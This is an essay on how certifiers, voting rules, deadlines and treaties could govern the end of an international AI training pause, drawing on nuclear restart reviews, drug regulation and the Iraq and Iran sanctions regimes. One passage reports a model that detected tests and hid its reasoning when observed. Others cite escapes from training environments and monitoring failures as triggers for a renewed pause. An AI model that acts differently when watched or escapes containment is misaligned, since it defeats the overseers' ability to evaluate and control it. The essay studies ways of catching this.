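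The US Department of Energy has long based the depth of its review before restarting a nuclear facility on why the facility closed. The department owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste stores, most of which private contractors run. *DOE O 425.1C* (2003), an order it has since replaced, required a full review when a facility had shut down for operating outside the limits of its safety analysis. Other restarts could have a lighter assessment, which can range from a checklist to something close to a full review, according to the department's *Procedure 7. Evaluating and Conducting Readiness Assessments (RAs)*.

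In the full procedure, the contractor first lists the restarts it plans and proposes which need a full review and which official should approve each one. The Department of Energy has to accept this plan before the contractor's review starts, because last-minute changes are expensive. The contractor then reviews itself and sends the department a memorandum saying it is ready to proceed. The department's local office checks the facility, and whether its own staff are ready to oversee it, before asking headquarters to begin a separate review.

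The Department of Energy's team sorts the faults it finds into those the contractor must fix before the restart and those it may fix afterwards. The department says that once the contractor has dealt with everything on the first list, the local office recommends the restart to the official who can authorise it. With two lists, reviewers can record a minor fault without blocking the restart, and the authorising official can see what is still wrong.

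The Department of Energy's order in force until 2024 stated that these reviews are not a tool for managers to achieve readiness. They were meant to verify independently that the contractor was already ready. An AI company could be tempted to submit a half-finished safety case, fix whatever the certifier found and resubmit it. The final version would then be free of the faults the certifier happened to look for, but might still contain others. The current order, *DOE O 425.1F*, also requires reviewers to conclude in their final report whether the restart can proceed safely, which the task group on the space shuttle had declined to do.

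The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico went through the full procedure. It buries waste from American nuclear weapons work in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. In February 2014 a truck caught fire in the mine. Nine days later a waste drum burst and released radioactive material, a little of which reached the surface. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The plant then buried no waste for almost three years.

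The department first aimed to reopen the plant in early 2016, on a schedule that left no spare time for known risks, and missed the date. The contractor, Nuclear Waste Partnership, completed its review that autumn, and the department's team followed with a separate one that found more to fix. The department authorised the restart on 23 December, and workers resumed burying waste on 4 January 2017. They began with waste already stored at the surface, and the plant took no shipments from other sites until April. It worked more slowly than before the accident because the contaminated ventilation system could support fewer people and machines underground.

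The department had its own reasons to want the plant reopened. It owned both the plant and the waste, which was accumulating at sites where it had promised state governments to remove it. Its review was a good check on the contractor's mistakes but a weak one on the wish to reopen, because both of them wanted that. New Mexico's environmental regulator, which also had to be satisfied, had less to gain from reopening. In an AI pause, at least one reviewer should similarly come from an organisation that doesn't benefit from the restart.

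### How many certifiers must agree

An extra certifier can make one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) analyses this by comparing organisations where a project needs everyone's approval with organisations where one approval is enough.

Suppose each of two certifiers wrongly passes an unready world 10 percent of the time and wrongly refuses a ready one 20 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, they pass an unready world 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and refuse a ready one 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If either approval is enough, they pass an unready world 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and refuse a ready one 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

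If two of three certifiers must agree, an unready world passes when exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 percent) or all three are (0.1 percent), for a total of 2.8 percent. The same calculation, using the error rate for a ready world, gives a 10.4 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it.

The last two columns of the table assume a 50% chance, before the review, that the world is ready. The value to the public uses the threshold model's gain of 1 and loss of 9.

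| Rule | Passes an unready world | Refuses a ready world | Chance that the world is ready after a pass | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier decides | 10% | 20% | 89% | −0.05 |
| Both of two must agree | 1% | 36% | 98% | +0.28 |
| Either of two is enough | 19% | 4% | 83% | −0.38 |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 10.4% | 97% | +0.32 |

A pass from one certifier leaves the chance of readiness just short of the 90 percent the public needs, so the public would be slightly better off staying in the pause without a review. Requiring passes from two of three certifiers works best in this example, but requiring passes from both of two certifiers works better if the chance of readiness before the review is below about 39 percent. If the harm from a failed exit were 99, requiring both would be better if that chance were below 87 percent.

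Repeating the review also favours the stricter rule. If two certifiers wrongly refuse a ready world this year, it can pass next year, and the chance that they refuse it twice in a row is only 13 percent. An unready world also gets more chances to pass. Over five reviews, it would pass at least once 5 percent of the time if both certifiers must agree, and 13 percent of the time if two out of three must. These figures assume that the certifiers' mistakes are independent from one review to the next, but a certifier who overlooked a flaw last year may well overlook it again.

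A two-out-of-three rule withstands a biased certifier better than a two-out-of-two rule, under which a certifier who always refuses would block every exit from the pause. If one of the three always refuses, the other two must both approve, so the chance of wrongly approving an exit is 1 percent and the chance of wrongly refusing one is 36 percent. If one always approves, approval from either of the others is enough, so the chances are 19 and 4 percent.

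The gain from extra certifiers vanishes if they all rely on the same evidence. If all three read a single test report, a misleading report misleads them all, and the error rates are 10 and 20 percent under every rule in the table. If they make the same mistakes in half of all cases and err independently in the rest, the two-out-of-three rule passes an unready world 6.4 percent of the time. That is lower than the 10 percent for one certifier but more than twice the 2.8 percent in the table.

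Relying on the same evidence is a serious risk in AI testing. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Three certifiers who all judged the model by its behaviour in tests would share this weakness. It would be better for one to try to break the model's containment, another to examine its internal activity, and a third to review the company's records and incident reports. Each should also commit to a verdict before reading the others', so that a confident first report doesn't sway the rest.

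### If nobody decides

A pause can lapse unless the decider renews it, as the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops would have done at each of its deadlines, or it can last until the decider ends it, like the whaling moratorium, which only a three-quarters majority can lift. If the pause lapses by default, people who want to prolong it have to defend their reasons and win a vote, which counters a bias toward ending it too late. If it continues by default, that burden falls on people who want to resume, which counters a bias toward ending it too early.

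Whether a pause lapses or continues by default, the side the default favours can win by stalling. On a council of nine that needs six votes to act, four members can end a pause by refusing to renew it if the default is to lapse, or prolong it by refusing to end it if the default is to continue. The default matters less when one side has a large majority, as in Switzerland's five renewals.

A lapsing pause also depends on how quickly the certifier can work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed American framework in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's staff and tools. A developer could gain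 from answering questions slowly, or from submitting several models at once. If an AI pause had the same default, a legislature could end it by cutting the certifier's budget, without voting on whether the conditions for ending it had been met.

In the threshold model, ending the pause too early is a worse mistake than ending it too late, so the pause should continue by default. This argument is weaker if each extra year of pause does more harm than the last, because the default would stay the same as the harm grew.

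The default could instead follow the certifiers, with their verdict taking effect if the decider does nothing for six months after they publish it. Neither side could then win by stalling the decider. But certifiers would settle a question of values whenever politicians wanted to avoid it, and companies and campaigners would have more reason to try to capture them.

### What deadlines do to judgement

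Drug regulation offers the best evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of decisions. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration collects fees from drug companies and aims to finish its reviews by set dates. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in the last two months had about five and a half times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

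The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 27.8. Agency officials disputed the data, and the journal published a correction, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The pattern has more support. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found bunching, and more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the agency's advisory committees suggested that deadlines could cut short the discussion late in a review.

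Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of the month and before national holidays, although no law sets those dates. Drugs approved at these times were also linked to more serious harm. Regulators appear to relax their standards when they want to finish pending work. This partly answers the objection that difficult drugs may take longer to review and might cause more harm whenever the agency approved them.

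American drug reviewers seem to rush to meet deadlines even though the default favours caution, since a missed deadline does not put a drug on the market. A certifier for an AI pause would probably feel the same pressure. It could meet the date without guessing if it were allowed to return a verdict of "not enough evidence" with a list of the missing tests. The reviews should also fall well away from the end of the year.

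Removing deadlines altogether would be worse, because a certifier biased toward certifying late could then wait indefinitely. A deadline that nobody enforces, like the whaling commission's in 1990, is little better than none.

### Terms and dissents

Staggered terms stop one government from choosing a whole panel. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one seat falls vacant every year, a government that lasts four years appoints four of the nine, one short of a majority. If members serve six-year terms and three seats fall vacant every two years, the same government appoints six. Long terms also protect bad members, so the rules need a way to remove someone for misconduct. But long terms don't protect members if the government can dismiss them at will, as President Trump did in 2025 with members of several American regulatory commissions.

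Published dissents are more useful when reviews repeat. If a member votes no and names an observation that would change their mind, others can hold them to it a year later. If that observation has been made and the member still votes no, everyone can see that the stated reason was not the real one.

Before each review, every member could also publish a forecast of the probability that an outside team will break out of a training environment during the tests. After several reviews, the decider could see who had been consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic. Five reviews with one forecast each would be too few to prove bias, but a dozen such forecasts at each review would reveal a strong tendency.

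### Relaxing in steps, and stopping again

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, regards halting progress and resuming later from a worse position as a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed of development as confidence in security rises or falls. The decider can build some of that flexibility into a pause by raising the training limit in steps, though many discussions treat a pause as either on or off.

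A small step needs less certainty if its failure would do less harm relative to its benefits. If a failed step would do four times as much harm as a successful one does good, the readiness threshold is 0.80 instead of 0.90. Each step also allows learning by doing, which a complete halt rules out. But several steps that each look safe could add up to an increase that the certifiers would have refused to approve all at once. The certifiers should therefore assess the total increase since the pause began as well as the latest step.

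Steps are safe only if someone can reverse them quickly, so the rules should list the triggers for pausing again. These might include an escape from a training environment, a monitoring system that stops working, or a model far more capable than its developer predicted. Any one of the three certifiers could order a temporary stop. With the error rates used above, all three would miss a real danger only 0.1 percent of the time, but at least one would raise a false alarm in a safe world 49 percent of the time. The stop should therefore end after 30 days unless a second certifier confirms it.

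A confirmed stop should last until a full review, as the Department of Energy's older order required after a facility had operated outside its safety limits. The rules can also restore the original limits unless the decider votes to keep them lifted, as in the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran.

### Waiting periods and domestic limits

Recent American proposals would slow AI development more than stop it, and they show what a review schedule might look like in law. Amodei's November essay includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without people. Under the terms quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company could not, for an initial 60 to 90 days, use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the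 period substantially.

This pause is short and ends by default on a set date, with no exit condition to meet, unless the agency acts to prolong it. A company biased toward ending the pause early therefore gains from anything that slows the agency down. The proposal is more useful than a delay to public release alone because it covers work inside the company. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a dangerous model could take control of AI research long before its developer released it, so intervening at release would probably come too late.

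The delay might be modest. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would push back full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence. The delay is short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one under review. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

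Delays of this size fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait delays it by about 2.1 days. At the 60-day rate, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days. The wait needed is probably longer, because the delay gained per day seems to shrink as the wait grows. The agency's power to extend the period therefore matters more than the initial length, but the proposal doesn't specify what evidence should lead the agency to extend it.

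The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, safety and security work is exempt, the company decides what counts as that work and what counts as capability research, and the essay names nobody who checks the 14 days. An embedded evaluator with access to a log of every job that used the new model could easily check them. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement.

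The AI Futures Project's own proposals go further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options for domestic law:

- A temporary halt to improving frontier models, enforced for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. This would leave 5 percent for everything else. Outside auditors would check the shares, and the government would adjust them as it measured capabilities.
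- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if its training finished some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would judge.

They would introduce these roughly in order, choosing either the compute shares or the nine-month rule. The halt would last until measures that allow training to resume were in place, so it would end when a procedure was working, as the American pause on gain-of-function research did. Auditors can count computing hours and dates, so a biased judge would have little room to distort the result. A company could still try to pass off capability research as safety work, but requiring it to publish the safety work makes that harder.

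The risk ceiling needs a certifier. Lifland and colleagues consider the ceiling the ideal regime if a government runs it well, but more vulnerable to one that is incompetent or malicious. The monthly limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed at 1 percent every month for five years would run a 45 percent chance of catastrophe over that period.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on auditors' judgements of safety cases soon. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and dangerous work would continue with official backing. This is a strong argument for using simple limits early in a pause. It applies less to later reviews if better ways of testing safety cases exist by then.

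All these proposals bind only American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A lead of that size could last through a waiting period, but not a five-year pause.

### A five-year calendar

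Suppose every country able to train frontier models agrees to a pause starting on 1 May 2028 and lasting five years, as Finke recommends. During the pause, no training run may use more than 10^24 FLOP. The three certifiers are a government AI institute, an outside testing team chosen by lot and a scientific panel.

Because better methods make a fixed limit less strict, the agreement defines the limit in 2028 terms, and technical staff convert it every year. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2029 counts as 10^24 in 2028 terms. Companies would have reason to hide improvements to keep the converted limit high, so embedded evaluators would have to measure the improvements themselves.

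| Decision date | Most that the decider may allow, in 2028 terms | The same limit in actual FLOP | Votes needed | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2029 | 10^24, as a rehearsal with no relaxation | 3.3 × 10^23 | None | Limit stays |
| 1 May 2030 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | Two of three | Limit stays |
| 1 May 2031 | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Two of three | Limit stays |
| 1 May 2032 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Two of three | Limit stays |
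| 1 May 2033 | End of all limits | None | All three | The certifiers' verdict takes effect on 1 November |

The FLOP limit barely changes from 2029 to 2032, but by 2032 companies could train models equivalent to those from a run 30 times larger than the original limit. A decision-maker who looked only at the FLOP limit would think the pause's restrictions had hardly changed.

The final vote must be unanimous among the three certifiers because abolishing the limits and inspections may be irreversible. At the error rates used above, they would wrongly refuse 49 percent of the time when the world is ready. That high rate is tolerable only because a refusal leaves the latest limit in place and brings a new review within a year. A certifier that publishes no verdict loses its fee and its place. The others then decide by unanimous vote, so no certifier can block the decision by staying silent.

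Each review takes six months. For the decision of 1 May 2030, it would run as follows:

- On 1 November 2029 the criteria freeze, and the decider draws the outside team's name.
- By 1 December the companies and preparation bodies complete their own reviews and state in writing that they are ready.
- Until the end of February the certifiers test separately, each with its own kind of evidence.
- On 1 March 2030 they publish their verdicts together, with one list of faults to fix before the step and another for afterwards.
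- Dissenters give their reasons by 31 March, and the certifiers reply by 30 April.
- On 1 May the decider accepts the verdict or gives written reasons for overruling it.
- The new limit applies once the certifiers have confirmed every repair on the first list themselves.
- By 1 August the companies complete the second list, or the old limit returns.

Suppose the outside team breaks out of a company's training environment twice in January 2030. It votes no, but the institute and the panel vote yes, so the step passes with the escape routes on the first list. The company needs until September to close them. The outside team then repeats its attack and fails to escape, so the limit rises four months late.

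In February 2031 another company's monitoring system stops recording for three days, and the outside team orders a temporary stop. The institute confirms the stop within 30 days, and the original limit returns. The May 2031 review considers only whether to restore the first step, and restores it. The limit rises to 10^25 in 2032, a year later than scheduled.

By May 2033 nobody has seen how a model trained at the last planned step behaves. The institute and the panel vote to end the limits anyway, but the outside team refuses, so the limits remain. In its dissent, the team names one missing test, a six-month trial of the monitors on a model trained at 3 × 10^25. The decider approves a supervised run of that size so that the trial can finish before the next review in May 2034. A company that had planned its largest training run for the summer of 2033 would lose at least a year, but it would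 know what evidence the outside team was waiting for.

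## Certifying an exit between rival states

A government can order its own companies to accept a certifier's verdict, but nobody can order the United States or China to do so. Each would have reasons to doubt a verdict that let the other restart, including that the certifier's staff may favor their home countries. Inspectors with enough access to certify a laboratory also have enough access to spy on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also endanger the state that allows it.

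Ending an AI pause may also shift power between the rivals. Suppose, in the threshold model, that resuming moves one unit of advantage from the country that is behind to the one that is ahead, whether or not the world is ready. The leader's threshold for resuming would then be 0.80 and the follower's 1.00, which in practice would never be met. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether to resume even if both accepted every finding in the certifier's report. The follower could prolong the pause indefinitely if both had to agree to end it, while the leader would decide alone if either could end it.

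The United Nations Security Council has twice tied the lifting of restrictions on a distrusted state to inspectors' findings. This arrangement failed in Iraq and worked for a while in Iran.

### Iraq after 1991

In April 1991, after the war over Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept the existing trade embargo in force. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. A new inspection commission, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gathered the evidence, but the Council decided whether Iraq had complied, and any of its five permanent members could veto that decision.

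Seven weeks later President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. That November President Clinton said the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Iraq had little reason to disarm openly if the United States would block the lifting of sanctions anyway.

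Iraq had also given the inspectors good reason to distrust it. Until July 1995, it denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping proper records, so it couldn't later prove they were gone.

The nuclear work came closest to completion. In October 1997 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of weapons material. Russia wanted the Council to declare this part finished, but the United States resisted. Paragraph 22 covered all the weapons together, so Iraq got no sanctions relief for finishing one part.

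In October 1998 the Council offered Iraq a comprehensive review, but the United States refused to let the offer mention paragraph 22. Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM the next day. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain began bombing. A few weeks later American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services, so Iraq had some reason to distrust the certifier.

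The UN Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iraq in May 2003, weeks after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam Hussein. American investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and abandoned its nuclear programme. Most of the disarmament had happened years before the Council lifted the sanctions, but no one had been able to prove it.

### The Iran nuclear deal

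In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme. It had to cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It also had to reduce its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and remove the core of a reactor at Arak and fill it with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the listed steps. The United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day.

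They could act so quickly because they had already decided. The Council had voted in July 2015 that its earlier sanctions would end when it received the IAEA's report, so no permanent member had a second chance to veto. The American and European governments had drafted their legal orders in October. In the Iraqi case, a favourable report would only have opened a debate in the Council.

Inspectors in Iran could also count centrifuges and weigh uranium, whereas in Iraq they had to establish that nothing was hidden. In a separate inquiry, the IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had worked on a bomb in a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. Iran denied this, but did not have to admit it to get sanctions relief. The parties to an AI pause could likewise require each state to declare its chips without first settling what it had secretly trained.

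A short, countable list leaves things out. American opponents of the Iran nuclear deal objected that it ignored Iran's missiles and that its limits would expire. A US law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was justified. President Trump certified both points twice in 2017, but in October he refused to certify the second. He withdrew the US from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. A certifier of an AI pause could settle the factual question just as well, and one of the governments could still withdraw.

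### A rule that a veto cannot block

The negotiators had prepared for Iranian cheating with a procedure called snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the relief in place, and if none passed, the old sanctions returned. Because the vote was on continuing the relief, Russia and China could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. The United States, Britain or France could bring them back by vetoing the resolution.

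The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Most Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal, and no sanctions returned in practice. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and had restricted inspections after Israeli and American air strikes in June. The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October. The three countries offered to delay if Iran restored the inspectors' access and resumed talks with the United States.

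On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions relief. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend it by six months failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called their return void, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. The rule had prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it couldn't make Russia and China enforce them. The sanctions also reduced what inspectors could see, because Iran responded by abandoning an inspection agreement it had reached with the IAEA earlier that month.

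Snapback would be harder to use in an AI pause. The Europeans had little trade with Iran left to lose, but a government that restored the training limits would stop its own companies as well as its rival's, so it would probably tolerate small breaches. A government whose companies were falling behind would instead be tempted to allege a breach to halt the leader. Under the Iran deal, a state needed only to believe that a serious breach had occurred to trigger snapback. An AI agreement could require the certifier to confirm the alleged facts within the 30 days, though this would give the accused state a reason to obstruct the certifier.

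### A pause that gets harder to hold

Iraq and Iran were each a single state restricted by a group of others. In an AI pause, rivals restrict one another, and the agreement can weaken as time passes. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. If the leader stopped on the first day and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

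Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement would catch up in 5.74 months. The other side would have less time to notice and respond, so it would need more monitoring to deter a breach. In the example, cooperation stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

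These dates depend on assumed national gains and costs, so they are only illustrations, but they suggest that refusing to certify is less safe between rivals than it looks. If the calendar first allows a higher limit after 24 months, this agreement would fail five months before the certifiers could first relax it. Gan also finds that cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries do matching safety research that each can verify. If the certifiers refuse at a review, the governments should decide at the same meeting whether to pay for more monitoring or to slow the growth in chips.

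### Building the pause into chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause," which would stop the growth in training power altogether. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones, some with an approved model built permanently into the circuits. Governments would register the older chips and gradually retire them. William Fithian, a co-author, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to disguise as ordinary use.

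The pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training methods improve, but this is an estimate of how long the barrier would hold, not an exit condition. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* ("How a pause in AI development could work"), leave the decision to pause to policymakers. The English version of their article, in Mint, does not specify who would judge when training may resume. It describes "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training chips for declared work. Whoever ran these preserves would have the best evidence on whether larger models were safe, but would also lose a privileged position when everyone else got training chips again.

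A state could formally leave this pause in a day, but it would still need chips to restart. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. The Dutch or German government could therefore delay an exit that the United States and China had both approved. China cannot yet build the whole supply chain itself, so a restart would favour the United States and its allies unless the agreement guaranteed China a share of the new chips. China would be wise to ask for that guarantee before its old chips were gone.

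The authors warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists. A company whose model was built into the world's chips for ten years might lobby to prolong the pause, even if it had opposed the pause at first.

### Breakout time

The Iran deal also offers a way to decide how strict a pause should be. Its American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, an interval known as the breakout time. A proposal from September 2026 applies the idea to AI. Governments would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. The proposal counts a system as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without people or help someone carry out an attack with a deadly virus.

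The author thinks fully self-improving AI may be only one or two years away, so the pause would probably begin with the destruction of some existing models, including GPT-6. This would leave a margin for error, since self-improving AI estimated to be three years away might arrive in one. The limit on permitted models could also become stricter later. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority overseeing the pause might order the deletion of the best permitted model.

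The proposal does not specify who would appoint this authority, how it would vote or what would end the pause. By its logic, the limits could loosen whenever the breakout time grew, for example because the world had fewer chips. But the breakout time is an estimate. If the target is 24 months, and American experts put the figure at 30 while Chinese experts put it at 20, the United States would want to relax the limits and China would want to tighten them. A state could block or force a change by sending experts whose estimates supported its position.

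The Iran deal avoided this argument because its binding limits were set in kilograms of uranium and numbers of centrifuges. The negotiators had already calculated the breakout time those limits implied. An AI agreement could also set limits on chips and training runs, and revisit the calculation behind them only at scheduled reviews. That calculation would be much less reliable than the one for Iran, which could start from the known amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs, because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

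### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, all new training stops at first and resumes only after long negotiations. Companies then have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but not release the weights. Gan describes a later pause that starts in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and ends in 2040.

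The governments would therefore judge the first exit by bargaining. If they disputed a training method, they would similarly "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it", according to a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes. The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. In one example from the scenario, a ban depends on the view of most nations, weighted by their bargaining power. The critic compares this with the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed on how to settle disputes before any arose, and doubts that China would join a body that could outvote it.

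One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and left nations to handle matters case by case. The author considered even this limited structure better than the status quo and offered to adopt a better design if someone proposed one. This is a fair defence of signing, because the agreement could start without a complete rulebook, but it helps less with the exit, when each government will already know which rule would favour it.

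Plan A relies on a threat instead of a certifier. China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could most easily attack them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. Either state could therefore block a restart by shutting down the other's computers, though it would lose its own. It could also use the threat to win a dispute unrelated to AI safety.

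The critic points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, while the evidence of a dangerous training run might be a divided panel of experts. A government could therefore hesitate until it was too late, and it might have little time to act. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and that a secret burst of AI research would then run about 25 times faster, doing in two weeks what would have taken a year.

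Even a government certain that its rival had cheated might prefer not to punish it. Under Plan A, China would have 20 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35 percent. Each would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach. If the two countries destroyed all the chips not in storage, the United States would have 80 percent of the remaining computing power and China 8 percent. By enforcing the agreement, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

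Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval. The two states would then need to trust an AI system with the most dangerous decision in the agreement before they had agreed that AI was safe enough to develop further. Forethought also suggests banning new chip factories and letting software advance slowly. Governments could add chips later if this failed, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. This approach would also give the certifiers some time to investigate a rival's breach.

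### Leaving without a certificate

Most arms treaties let a state withdraw without anyone else's approval. Finke finds a standard clause in several of them that lets a state leave, after giving notice, if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. If the certifier refused to let a government restart, that government could withdraw instead, which would end a pause between two countries.

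North Korea used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause in this way. It announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, weeks after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and left the treaty in January 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal, but that did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

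States with nothing to hide may also use the withdrawal clause. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, arguing that it needed protection from terrorists and hostile states that the treaty had not foreseen. A country in an AI pause might have an equally serious reason to leave if a state outside the agreement were about to overtake it. Finke would allow withdrawal because of this danger, but would omit the clause if no outside state could develop frontier AI.

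Even if the treaty omits the clause, the general law of treaties allows a state, in rare cases, to claim that circumstances have changed so fundamentally that the treaty no longer binds it. Finke gives the rise of an outside competitor as one likely basis for such a claim.

The notice period matters more than the formula. Finke recommends four months, but about 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in one study require longer notice. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind the leader but has equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months. If it began training secretly on the day it gave notice, it could be almost level before the other side was free to respond. Inspections and limits should therefore stay fully in force until the notice expires.

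The agreement could also make it harder to use withdrawal to escape an unfavourable verdict. A withdrawing state would have to name the events that justified leaving, and before the notice period ended, the certifier would report publicly on whether they had happened. The notice period could be a year instead of four months if a state gave notice within six months of a refusal to certify. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers some precedent for such limits. Its notice period is 12 months, and a state that is fighting a war when the period ends remains bound until the war is over. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and the United States and China might likewise refuse to sign an AI agreement that was hard to leave.
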